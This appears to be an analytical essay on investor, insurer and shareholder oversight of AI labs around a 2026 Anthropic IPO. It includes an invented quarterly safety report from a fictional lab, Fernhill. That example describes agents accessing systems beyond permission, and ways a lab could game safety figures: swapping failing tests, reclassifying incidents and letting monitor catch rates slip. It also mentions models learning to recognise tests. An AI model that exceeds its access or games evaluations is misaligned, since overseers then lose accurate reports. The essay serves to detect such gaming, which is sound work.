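The reviews can miss serious damage. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor the government's inspectors had caught it. The plant stayed shut for two years.

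INPO still keeps its ratings confidential, so an investor in a power company can't read them. The secrecy encourages staff to speak frankly, and NEIL can act on the ratings without publishing them. Labs could likewise share an insurer that sees all their safety information but makes only their premiums public. This would be harder for labs because Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, whereas most power companies in the 1980s had regional monopolies and lost nothing by showing a neighbor how they ran a plant. There are also only a handful of leading labs, so one large accident could bankrupt a mutual insurer along with the member that caused it.

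### The investors who asked Anthropic to wait

In September 2026, Sam Altman called a stock market debut for OpenAI "ill-advised", while Anthropic pressed ahead with its own, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026). On October 14, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Anthropic to delay its debut. Levine oversees $330 billion in pension funds for more than 750,000 teachers, police officers, firefighters and other city workers.

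Levine wrote to Dario Amodei urging Anthropic to pause its initial public offering (IPO) until it had fully and openly addressed the concerns it had itself raised about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*. He pointed out that Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down, and argued that the same caution should apply to the timing of the IPO. He also warned that a catastrophic accident after the listing could lower the share price, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026).

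The letter was a weak threat because the funds had only about $7 million exposed to Anthropic, or 0.002% of their assets. They would have to own more after the listing, because they invest in the Russell 3000 and other share indexes that Anthropic was expected to join. 东方财富网's *纽约市审计长要求Anthropic推迟IPO 直到AI风险得到更好控制* (2026) reported that, according to a spokesperson for Levine, the funds would then automatically become long-term investors. An investor that has to buy the shares can't credibly threaten to stay away, but it also can't easily sell them after bad news, so Levine had good reason to speak before the sale.

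By October 16, Anthropic had opened communication with the New York City Comptroller, according to a post on X relayed by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). No outcome had emerged by then. Anthropic also announced METR's embedded team that week, but the letter probably did not prompt the announcement, because Anthropic had promised embedded evaluators in September.

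On November 2, Levine again called for Anthropic to deal with safety and its governance structure before listing, this time with more attention to shareholder rights, according to Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026). In May, New York City Comptroller (2026) had announced a letter in which Levine, the New York State comptroller and the head of California's largest public pension fund raised similar objections to the reported plans for control of SpaceX. Together they represented more than $1 trillion.

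The SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, instead put pressure on the banks managing the sale. On October 21, it asked Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan to postpone the sale. On November 10, it urged prospective investors to be cautious, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* page.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The broadest criticism came on November 18, the day before the shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists signers who rarely agree about AI, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. By November 24, the center had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

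The center accused Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as one of its main advantages, of dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The first accusation is the most useful to an investor, because anyone can check it by comparing Anthropic's warnings with what it tells investors. Anthropic could answer that it is consistent to think a technology is dangerous and to want to develop it more carefully than rivals would. That defense depends on Anthropic being more careful, which the second accusation disputes.

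The statement contained no incident count or test result, and Anthropic had announced the change to its promises nine months earlier. The statement mainly showed how many well-informed people held a low opinion of the company. That is of some use to an investor without the time to read a safety framework, but it is still opinion. The signers also had different reasons, so it is hard to say what Anthropic would have to do to change their minds.

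### Whether any of it affected the price

Anthropic went public in November as planned. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, compared with the 825 million it had originally offered at $70 to $78 (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The sale raised $81 billion, about a third more than the original offer would have raised at the middle of its price range. On November 19, the first day of trading, the shares closed at just over $97, up 17%, while US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

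So the campaign didn't delay the sale, and if it lowered the price, strong demand hid the effect. There is weak evidence that it did lower the price. In September and October, Anthropic was reportedly aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion, but the $83 price valued it at $1.5 trillion and the original price range at about $1.3 to $1.4 trillion. Some of that drop came after Levine's letter. But technology shares had also fallen, and neither of the two skeptics Krudy quoted mentioned safety. One thought the valuation was too high given the doubts about competition and market size, and the other advised against buying newly listed shares in general.

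The November 18 statement had almost no chance to affect the offer price, because Anthropic set the price the same day. It could have affected the first day's trading, when the shares rose. The price alone can't show whether investors ignored safety. Some may have studied the risks and decided that the price was low enough to compensate for them, and others may have regarded Anthropic as safer than its rivals.

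### Votes that can't win

After a company goes public, its shareholders can propose resolutions at the annual meeting. Most are advisory, but managers often respond to those that get a lot of support. In 2024, about 37.5% of votes at Apple and 43% at Netflix backed proposals from the AFL-CIO, an American federation of labor unions, for reports on how the companies use AI. That December, about 36% of votes at Microsoft backed a proposal for a report on the data it uses to train AI. All three proposals failed, but they got much more support than most shareholder proposals on social issues that year.

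Shareholder proposals would do worse at Anthropic. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so the other shareholders can't pass anything without them. If 43% of the other votes backed a proposal and the founders opposed it, the official result would be 0.43 × 49.9%, or about 21%. Anthropic should also publish the result without the founders' votes, to show how the other shareholders voted.

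Shareholders' latest proposals on AI are about financial returns rather than safety. On November 30, the SOC Investment Group announced proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, asking each company to disclose how much revenue its AI brings in and how much revenue it needs to earn a competitive return. Shareholders have not yet voted on them.

Delaware law gives Anthropic's shareholders another option because the company is a public benefit corporation. Anyone who owns at least $2 million of a listed company's shares, or 2% of the total if that is less, can sue the directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. A pension fund could easily own that much. But the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. A lawsuit would therefore probably succeed only in an extreme case.

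The founders, managers and directors therefore hold most of the power to stop a release, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the directors. Al Bayan reported that the prospectus says Anthropic may slow or stop development if it concludes that the risks exceed the available safeguards. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests testing whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target. An investor could ask when somebody last delayed a release for safety reasons, what the delay cost, and whether that person still has the job.

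### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Many insurance policies don't mention AI, so a company's ordinary liability insurance might cover the damage if its chatbot gives harmful advice. Insurers have been moving to exclude such claims. Since January 2026, they have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for much of the American insurance industry, to exclude harm arising from generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted a broader "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability.

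Most insurers have not seen labs' safety figures, so for now, when they exclude a lab's AI agents from coverage, it mostly means that they can't estimate the risk. If insurers have read the lab's figures and still refuse to cover its agents, customers should want to know why.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured companies against AI models that perform worse than promised since 2018, and the Canadian company Armilla began selling a similar policy through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, has written a safety standard for AI agents and offers insurance to companies that pass an audit against it. Linking insurance to the audit makes sense because an insurer that pays the claims wants the audit to be strict. The arrangement works less well if the startup earns more from certifying companies than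 it would lose on claims.

The labs need far more insurance than this market offers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though others put the figure lower. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single lawsuit by authors whose books it had copied.

The harder problem for insurers is that AI failures may all happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million because of an AI agent. On average, it will pay 1,000 × 1% × $10 million = $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will almost never face more than about 20 claims in a year, so it needs about $200 million available. But if all 1,000 companies use the same model and one flaw affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10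 billion in the other. The average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer needs 50 times as much money available. Insurers should therefore ask their clients which models they use, and they would especially benefit from the disclosures that the Partnership on AI wants from ordinary companies.

Anthropic has warned that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover an AI catastrophe. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had about $715 billion of capital worldwide at the end of 2024, according to the insurance broker Aon. A $10 trillion disaster would cost 14 times that, and most of the capital already backs policies against hurricanes and earthquakes.

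The nuclear industry's pooled liability insurance is a partial model for AI labs. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress extended in 2024 for another 40 years, the owners of each American nuclear site carry $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. The law shields the industry from claims above that amount unless Congress acts. Eight AI labs could create a fund of the same size by pledging $2 billion each, which the largest could afford. Lawmakers should be wary of copying the shield, because it would reduce the labs' incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

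### Where shareholders' interest stops

If a lab worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's value at its offer price, had a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm would be 0.1% × $10 trillion, or $10 billion a year. But shareholders can lose at most $1.5 trillion, so their expected loss would be at most 0.1% × $1.5 trillion, or $1.5 billion a year.

Suppose that a safeguard costing $4 billion a year would remove the danger. Society would be $6 billion a year better off with it, but the shareholders would be at least $2.5 billion worse off. Better disclosure doesn't solve this, because shareholders who cared only about the value of their shares in the lab would vote against the safeguard even if they understood the danger perfectly.

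Widely diversified investors might vote differently, because they also own parts of the other companies that the disaster would damage. Madison Condon made this argument about climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020). Suppose half of the $10 trillion in harm falls on other listed companies. Investors who own shares in every company would then together lose up to $1.5 trillion + $5 trillion = $6.5 trillion. Their expected loss is $6.5 billion a year, so the safeguard is worth buying for them at $4 billion. New York City's pension funds are in roughly this position, which may explain why Levine took such an interest in a company that made up so little of their assets.

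The argument is right about these investors' interests but overstates their power. Roberto Tallarita objects in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) that index fund managers owe duties to each fund separately, so they can't simply sacrifice one fund's returns to benefit another's. At Anthropic, founders who presumably have much of their wealth in the company also outvote the diversified investors. Even if the diversified investors had control, they would reject a safeguard costing $8 billion that prevented $10 billion of expected harm, because their portfolios would bear only part of that harm. The rest would fall on people who may own no shares, and a death affects a portfolio only through the loss of a worker or customer.

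Hart, who signed the November statement, argued with Luigi Zingales in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that many shareholders would accept lower returns to avoid harming others. Their willingness could help with the $8 billion safeguard if fund managers asked their clients about this and the founders listened.

Courts could also make labs pay for more of the expected harm before a disaster happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes that they award extra damages when a smaller accident shows that a lab was running a risk of harm too large for it to pay for. A lab whose agent did $10 million of damage might then owe far more if the same failure could easily have become a disaster. This would give shareholders a financial reason to care about the whole risk. But judges and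 juries would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and different courts could reach very different figures.

### A statement of risks to everyone else

Chakravorti argues that Anthropic's prospectus covers the losses AI could cause its shareholders but omits the harm its products could do to everyone else. He wants the company to also file a "Public Risk Statement". He thinks its existing disclosures about its public benefit describe effort rather than results.

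Chakravorti and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who bore the consequences and what remedies exist. He says the prospectus has gaps when compared with the register, mentioning people's overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentioning that workers may lose skills they no longer practice. A Public Risk Statement would have to explain who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He argues that investors need this information too, because AI's productivity gains look larger than they are if nobody counts the cost of checking.

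The proposal fills a gap and resembles the double materiality test in European sustainability reporting. But several of Chakravorti's examples have little to do with Anthropic. In one, which predates Claude, a fraud detection algorithm wrongly flagged people in the Netherlands. If each lab had to report on the harms of AI in general, their reports would all be the same. A lab's statement should cover harm that investigators have traced to its own models, its best estimate of the harm they have missed, and the dangers it thinks its future models will pose.

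A law requiring such a statement might face the same First Amendment challenge as California's climate risk reporting law. Anthropic could publish the statement voluntarily, as it does its public benefit report, and have an outside auditor check the figures.

The estimate for catastrophes would be very rough. If a lab could say only that its yearly chance of causing $10 trillion of harm was between 0.01% and 1%, the expected harm would be between $1 billion and $100 billion a year. Even so, a reader could compare the lower figure with what the lab spends on preventing catastrophes. If the lab spent $200 million a year, it would have to explain why it wasn't spending more.

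## A worked example: reading a safety statement over two quarters

A lab's quarterly safety report could fit on one page. The statement below is from Fernhill, an imaginary lab that sells AI agents. All the figures are invented.

| | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 6 | 5 |
| Hours of agent use | 2.0 million | 1.0 million |
| Median time to detection | 9 days | 31 days |
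| Overdue safety fixes | 4 | 11 |
| Threshold tests passed | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 (one test replaced) |
| Audit opinion | Clean | Qualified |

> Notes: An incident is serious if an agent changes, copies or deletes data on a system its user had not given it access to, and this affects someone outside Fernhill. We count incidents that began in the quarter and that we found by its last day. A model passes a threshold test if it scores below the capability threshold in our safety framework. The auditor qualified its April–June opinion because our activity logs were incomplete for 19 days in May.

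Fernhill's managers could truthfully tell investors that serious incidents had fallen by 17%, from six to five. But customers used the agents for half as many hours, 1.0 million instead of 2.0 million, so the rate rose by 67%, from 3 incidents per million hours to 5.

### Whether the rate really rose

With only 11 incidents in total, chance could easily have produced the increase. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) describes a way to check this without knowing the normal rate. The method takes the total as given and calculates how the incidents would be likely to divide between the two periods if the true rate had stayed the same.

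Fernhill's agents ran for 3 million hours, a third of them in the second quarter. If the rate was constant, each incident had a 1/3 chance of falling in that quarter, and on average 11/3, or about 3.7, would have done so. The chance of exactly k incidents is

C(11, k) × (1/3)ᵏ × (2/3)¹¹⁻ᵏ

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k incidents out of 11. Adding up the results for k = 5 to k = 11 gives 28.9%. So even if nothing had changed at Fernhill, five or more of the 11 incidents would fall in the second quarter about 29% of the time. Fernhill would have needed nine incidents that quarter, or three times the earlier rate, for this probability to drop below the usual 5% cutoff.

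An investor who hears that the increase is "not statistically significant" should understand that the true rate may still have risen a lot. At 95% confidence, the figures are compatible with a true second-quarter rate anywhere from 0.4 to 6.5 times the first quarter's.

The calculation also assumes that the incidents were independent. If a single flaw caused three of the five, Fernhill had only three separate failures that quarter, which is weaker evidence of a general decline. And if a faster model did the same work in half the time, incidents per task fell.

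### What the other lines add

The increase in median detection time from nine days to 31 is harder to dismiss. At least three of the five incidents must have taken 31 days or more to find, so one unlucky case can't explain the change. One possible innocent explanation is that Fernhill installed better monitors in June and they uncovered incidents from April.

Slow detection also makes the incident count less reliable, because Fernhill counts only the incidents it had found by June 30. If half of all incidents take more than 31 days to find, Fernhill had found at most half of those that began in the last 31 days of the quarter. If incidents were spread evenly over the quarter's 91 days, at least 0.5 × 31/91, or 17%, had not yet been found. The same reasoning gives a minimum of only 5% for the first quarter. The true second-quarter number was then probably six or more, which would eliminate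 the reported fall.

Overdue fixes rose from four to 11. A thorough security review can turn up many weaknesses at once, but a fix becomes overdue only when staff miss its deadline. The same engineers often investigate incidents and repair the faults, so a staff shortage could explain both the overdue fixes and the slow detection.

The threshold test result is 12 out of 12 in both quarters, but one of the tests was replaced. Labs have good reasons to replace a test, for example if the questions have leaked or the model has learned to recognize it. A reader can't tell whether the lab had such a reason or replaced the test because the model was about to fail it.

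The qualified opinion concerns 19 of the quarter's 91 days. If Fernhill could detect no incidents on those days, it found its five incidents in about 790,000 hours of use, or 6.3 per million hours. The missing logs may also have slowed detection, in which case those two lines partly reflect the same problem.

An investor can combine the evidence roughly. Suppose she initially saw a 20% chance that Fernhill's controls had deteriorated enough to double the incident rate. The split of six and five is only 1.35 times as likely if the rate doubled as if it stayed the same, so the incident counts raise her estimate to 25%. If she judges that the other changes, taken together, are five times as likely at a lab with deteriorating controls as at one without, her estimate rises to 63%. She should keep that factor of five modest because the lines may share a cause, but most of her concern should still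 come from the lines below the incident count.

### What to ask Fernhill

| Who asks | Question | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | Why did agent use halve? | Customers left after an incident, or Fernhill moved the work to systems that the statement doesn't cover |
| Investor | How many January–March incidents have you found since March 31? | Several, since the April–June count will then probably rise too |
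| Customer | Did any of the five incidents involve the model and the type of access we use? | Yes, and Fernhill had not told us |
| Customer | Which overdue fixes affect our systems, and when will you finish them? | Some do, but there is no date |
| Director | Who replaced the threshold test, and had they seen the latest result from the old one? | The team releasing the model replaced it after a near failure |
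| Director | Why were the logs incomplete, and which managers knew in May? | Someone turned logging off to save money, and managers learned of it from the auditor |
| Director | How many of the 11 overdue fixes came out of earlier incidents? | Most of them |

Fernhill could answer all of these without revealing how its monitors work. The customer has the most urgent decision. A contract that requires notice within a day of discovery is little help if discovery takes a month, so a hospital using Fernhill's agents might restrict their access to patient records until Fernhill has repaired its logs.

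### Five ways to improve the figures without improving safety

Fernhill could make its next statement look much better without making its agents safer, most simply by reclassifying some serious incidents as moderate. Readers could suspect this if serious incidents fell while moderate ones rose, or if many cases were just short of the definition of "serious". Fernhill should publish the count at every severity level, and the auditor should regrade a random sample without seeing Fernhill's grades. If three of the 60 incidents graded moderate were actually serious, an auditor who regraded 20 would have a 71% chance of picking at least one of the three (1 − (40/60 × 39/59 × 38/58)). Regrading all 60 would be better and wouldn't take long.

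Fernhill could also change the denominator. If it started counting the time agents spend waiting for instructions, its 1.0 million hours might become 1.8 million, and the rate would fall from 5 to 2.8, slightly below the first quarter's. Reported hours would then grow much faster than completed tasks or sales. To prevent a misleading drop in the rate, the auditor could check the hours against customers' bills, and Fernhill could recalculate earlier quarters whenever it changes the definition.

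A lab that replaces tests can choose ones its model happens to pass. If the model has a 70% chance of passing each candidate test, and Fernhill tries three without disclosing it, the model has a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) of passing at least one. A perfect score from a changing set of tests is a warning sign, especially if the lab drops the tests on which its models came closest to the threshold. Fernhill should register the new test with its auditor before running it, then publish the results of both the old and new tests for at least one quarter.

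A lab can also move risky work outside the reporting boundary, for example to a research division, a subsidiary or a contractor. Enron similarly used partnerships to keep debt off its balance sheet. At Fernhill, the sign would be a halving of reported agent use while the company's total computing use barely changed. The auditor should reconcile the two figures, and the statement should list every excluded system with its share of total use.

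The hardest method to detect is monitoring less closely. If there are ten incidents each quarter and Fernhill lets its monitors' catch rate slip from 80% to 50%, the reported number falls from eight to five. The best safeguard is for the auditor to plant violations and measure what share the monitors catch. The statement's most serious omission is that it doesn't include a catch rate measured this way.

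Until Fernhill publishes one, readers could learn something from who found each incident. Suppose Fernhill's monitors found four of the five, customers independently noticed three, and two were on both lists. The monitors caught two of the three that customers noticed, which suggests a catch rate of 2/3 and a true total of 4 / (2/3) = 6. If the monitors and customers had each found three, with only one in common, the reported count would still be five, but the catch rate would be 1/3 and the estimated total 3 / (1/3) = 9. These estimates are very rough with so few incidents, but a growing share of incidents that only outsiders notice is a bad sign.

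### The missing small losses

Auditing Fernhill's statement would reduce these problems but probably not eliminate them, because companies seem to manage audited financial figures too. If researchers sort thousands of companies by profit relative to size, the number of companies should change smoothly from just below zero to just above it. *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses* (Burgstahler and Dichev, 1997) found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. It also found unusually few small decreases from the previous year's earnings and unusually many small increases.

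Their test compares the number of companies in each narrow band of profit with the average of the bands on either side. If the bands on either side of the one just below zero contain 120 and 220 companies, that band should contain about 170. If it contains only 90, some companies have probably found a way to report a profit instead of a small loss. Burgstahler and Dichev suggested that managers do this because outsiders use simple rules of thumb, such as whether a company made a profit, or because people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

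Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003) challenged this interpretation in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?* They looked at accruals, the part of profit that comes from accounting entries and estimates instead of cash received or paid. Accruals of the kind managers can influence were unusually high at companies with small profits, but also at companies with small losses, so inflated estimates could not clearly explain the gap. Some managers may have worked harder to reach a profit. Taxes may also contribute, because they pull profits toward zero.

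The accounting researchers Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton went further, arguing that the gap came largely from how others had scaled and selected their data. Burgstahler and Chuk (*Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, 2015) replied that Durtschi and Easton had hidden the gap by using bands of the same width for companies of every size. A billion-dollar company can shift its profit by far more than a $10 million company. When Burgstahler and Chuk adjusted the bands for size, the gap reappeared in all but the smallest 25% of companies, where the evidence was inconclusive.

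The timing of the gap's disappearance also supports the view that managers caused it. *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared* (Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson, 2015) found that the gap vanished soon after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. If scaling or selection had created the gap, it should have survived the new law. *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025) found that the gap persisted in unaudited quarterly earnings. The law changed many things at once, so we can't attribute the whole difference to auditing, but the contrast is a good reason to have a lab's quarterly safety figures audited as well as its annual ones.

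Finance chiefs think manipulation is common. IR Magazine's *One in five firms intentionally misrepresents earnings, say CFOs* (2016) describes a survey of 375 CFOs, who believed that up to a fifth of companies intentionally misrepresent their earnings while staying within accounting rules. The researchers estimated the typical misstatement at about 10 cents per dollar of earnings. These are opinions, mostly about other companies, but they don't depend on the disputed gap.

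Financial manipulation tends to reverse, which helps investors. If a company understates its bad debts by $10 this year, it has to report $10 less profit when the customers fail to pay. Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025), in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management*, used such reversals to look for manipulation. They found patterns consistent with it, though they acknowledged that researchers still disagree about how to interpret the evidence.

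Some safety manipulation would reverse in the same way. If Fernhill delayed counting an incident until after June 30, it should appear in a later revision, so every statement should show both the original and revised figures for earlier quarters. But an incident that nobody looks for may never appear in any statement. Readers of safety figures therefore need checks such as planted violations more than readers of financial accounts do.

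### When a bonus makes a lab less safe

Fernhill's directors might respond to the second quarter by paying the safety team a bonus for each overdue fix it completes. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed how such a bonus can backfire when a job includes other tasks that the employer can't measure. One of their examples was paying teachers by their students' test scores, which could lead the teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. They also mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

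At Fernhill, the unmeasured task might be searching old records for unnoticed incidents. Searching is hard to reward because someone who finds nothing may have been careless, or there may have been nothing to find. Suppose each member of the team willingly works 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how the hours are divided. If the directors ask for 20 hours of fixing and 20 of searching, they will get both. If they add a bonus for fixing, the team may work a few more hours, but it will spend all its time on fixes.

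Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, a fixed wage is better than any bonus proportional to the measured result. This holds even if the employee doesn't mind uncertain pay. The usual explanation for weak incentives was that employees do mind it.

Most tasks compete less completely than this. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula, leaving out the adjustment for risk, gives the best bonus for an extra hour on the measured task as

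bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d

Here B₁ is the value of an extra hour of fixing, B₂ is the value of an hour of searching, and d is the hours of searching lost for each extra hour of fixing. If fixing is worth $200 an hour, searching is worth $300, and each extra hour of fixing displaces half an hour of searching, the best bonus is $200 − $300 × 0.5 = $50. If it displaces a full hour, the result is −$100, so Fernhill should not pay a bonus. If repairing faults teaches engineers where to look, and each extra hour of fixing leads to 0.2 more hours of searching, the best bonus is $200 + $300 × 0.2 = $260. When luck or measurement error affects the results and employees dislike risk, the best bonus is closer to zero.

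So Fernhill's directors would need to know how much the two tasks compete, and they can't learn that from the theory. Paying no bonus can also backfire, as it seems to have done with BP's safety tasks at Texas City.

Dividing the work between people would help. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that employers should group easily measured tasks into one job, with stronger incentives, and put tasks that are harder to measure in a separate job. Fernhill could pay its engineers a bonus for completed fixes and have a different team, on fixed salaries, search for unknown incidents. An auditor would still have to check that the engineers had repaired the faults and had not just started with the easiest ones.

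The same problem can arise when outsiders reward a lab for a published figure. If a covenant raises Fernhill's interest rate when its monitors catch too few planted violations, managers will have a reason to improve the monitors, but also to take staff away from dangers the drills don't cover. A lender could reduce this risk by keeping the penalty moderate and adding some flat rules. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that employers often restrict what people may do when they can't measure performance well. Fernhill's lender could require it to suspend any agent whose activity it can't log, and the auditor could check compliance by comparing the logs with customers' bills.
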